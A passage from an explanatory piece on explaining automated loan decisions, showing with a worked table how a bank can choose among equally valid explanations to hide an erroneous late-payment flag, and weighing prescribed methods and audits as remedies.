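For other errors, they propose letting people choose a limited number of changes to test on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. The declined loan applicant could use one query to see what the model would decide without the late-payment flag. The limit is necessary because someone with enough queries could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Case workers also cost money, so counterfactuals lose much of their appeal as a cheap way to comply with the law.

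### When the bank chooses the explanation

A company may not want an applicant to discover a mistake, since that could lead to a complaint or a claim for damages. In *Post-hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg argue that explanations are unreliable when the giver and the receiver have opposed interests. The same decision has many valid explanations, and the giver chooses which one the receiver sees.

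In the loan example, the bank can get any of three reasons by choosing a different approved applicant as the reference:

| Reference income | Reference debt | Reference flag | Reference score | Only reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 1 | 50 | Income |
| 30 | 15 | 1 | 50 | Debt |
| 30 | 20 | 0 | 60 | Late payments |

All three explanations are correct. If the bank suspects that its late-payment record is wrong and wants to avoid an appeal, it can tell the applicant that their income was too low. The applicant cannot know that the other two exist. Model owners also have other ways to shape what explainers show.

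The law could prescribe the explanation method. If a regulator fixed the reference input, the model output to explain, the treatment of missing features and the number of reasons, the bank could no longer pick a convenient explanation for each applicant. This would remove much of the freedom that Bordt and colleagues object to, but a prescribed method can still make the wrong comparison. With a fixed reference of 40, 20 and 1, every late payer would be compared with another late payer, so none would learn that the late payment counted against them. A bank could also choose among equally accurate models and use the one whose reasons look best.

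Audits can address some of this. An auditor with access to the model can check whether the bank's explanations are accurate and whether different references would have produced very different reasons. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling already provides for an authority or court to see information that the company withholds from the applicant. An auditor who can query the model may not need the bank's explanations to find out how the model treats late payers. But an audit of the model wouldn't reveal that one applicant's flag is wrong, because the model works as intended. The applicant is most likely to notice the error, but only if the bank discloses the record.
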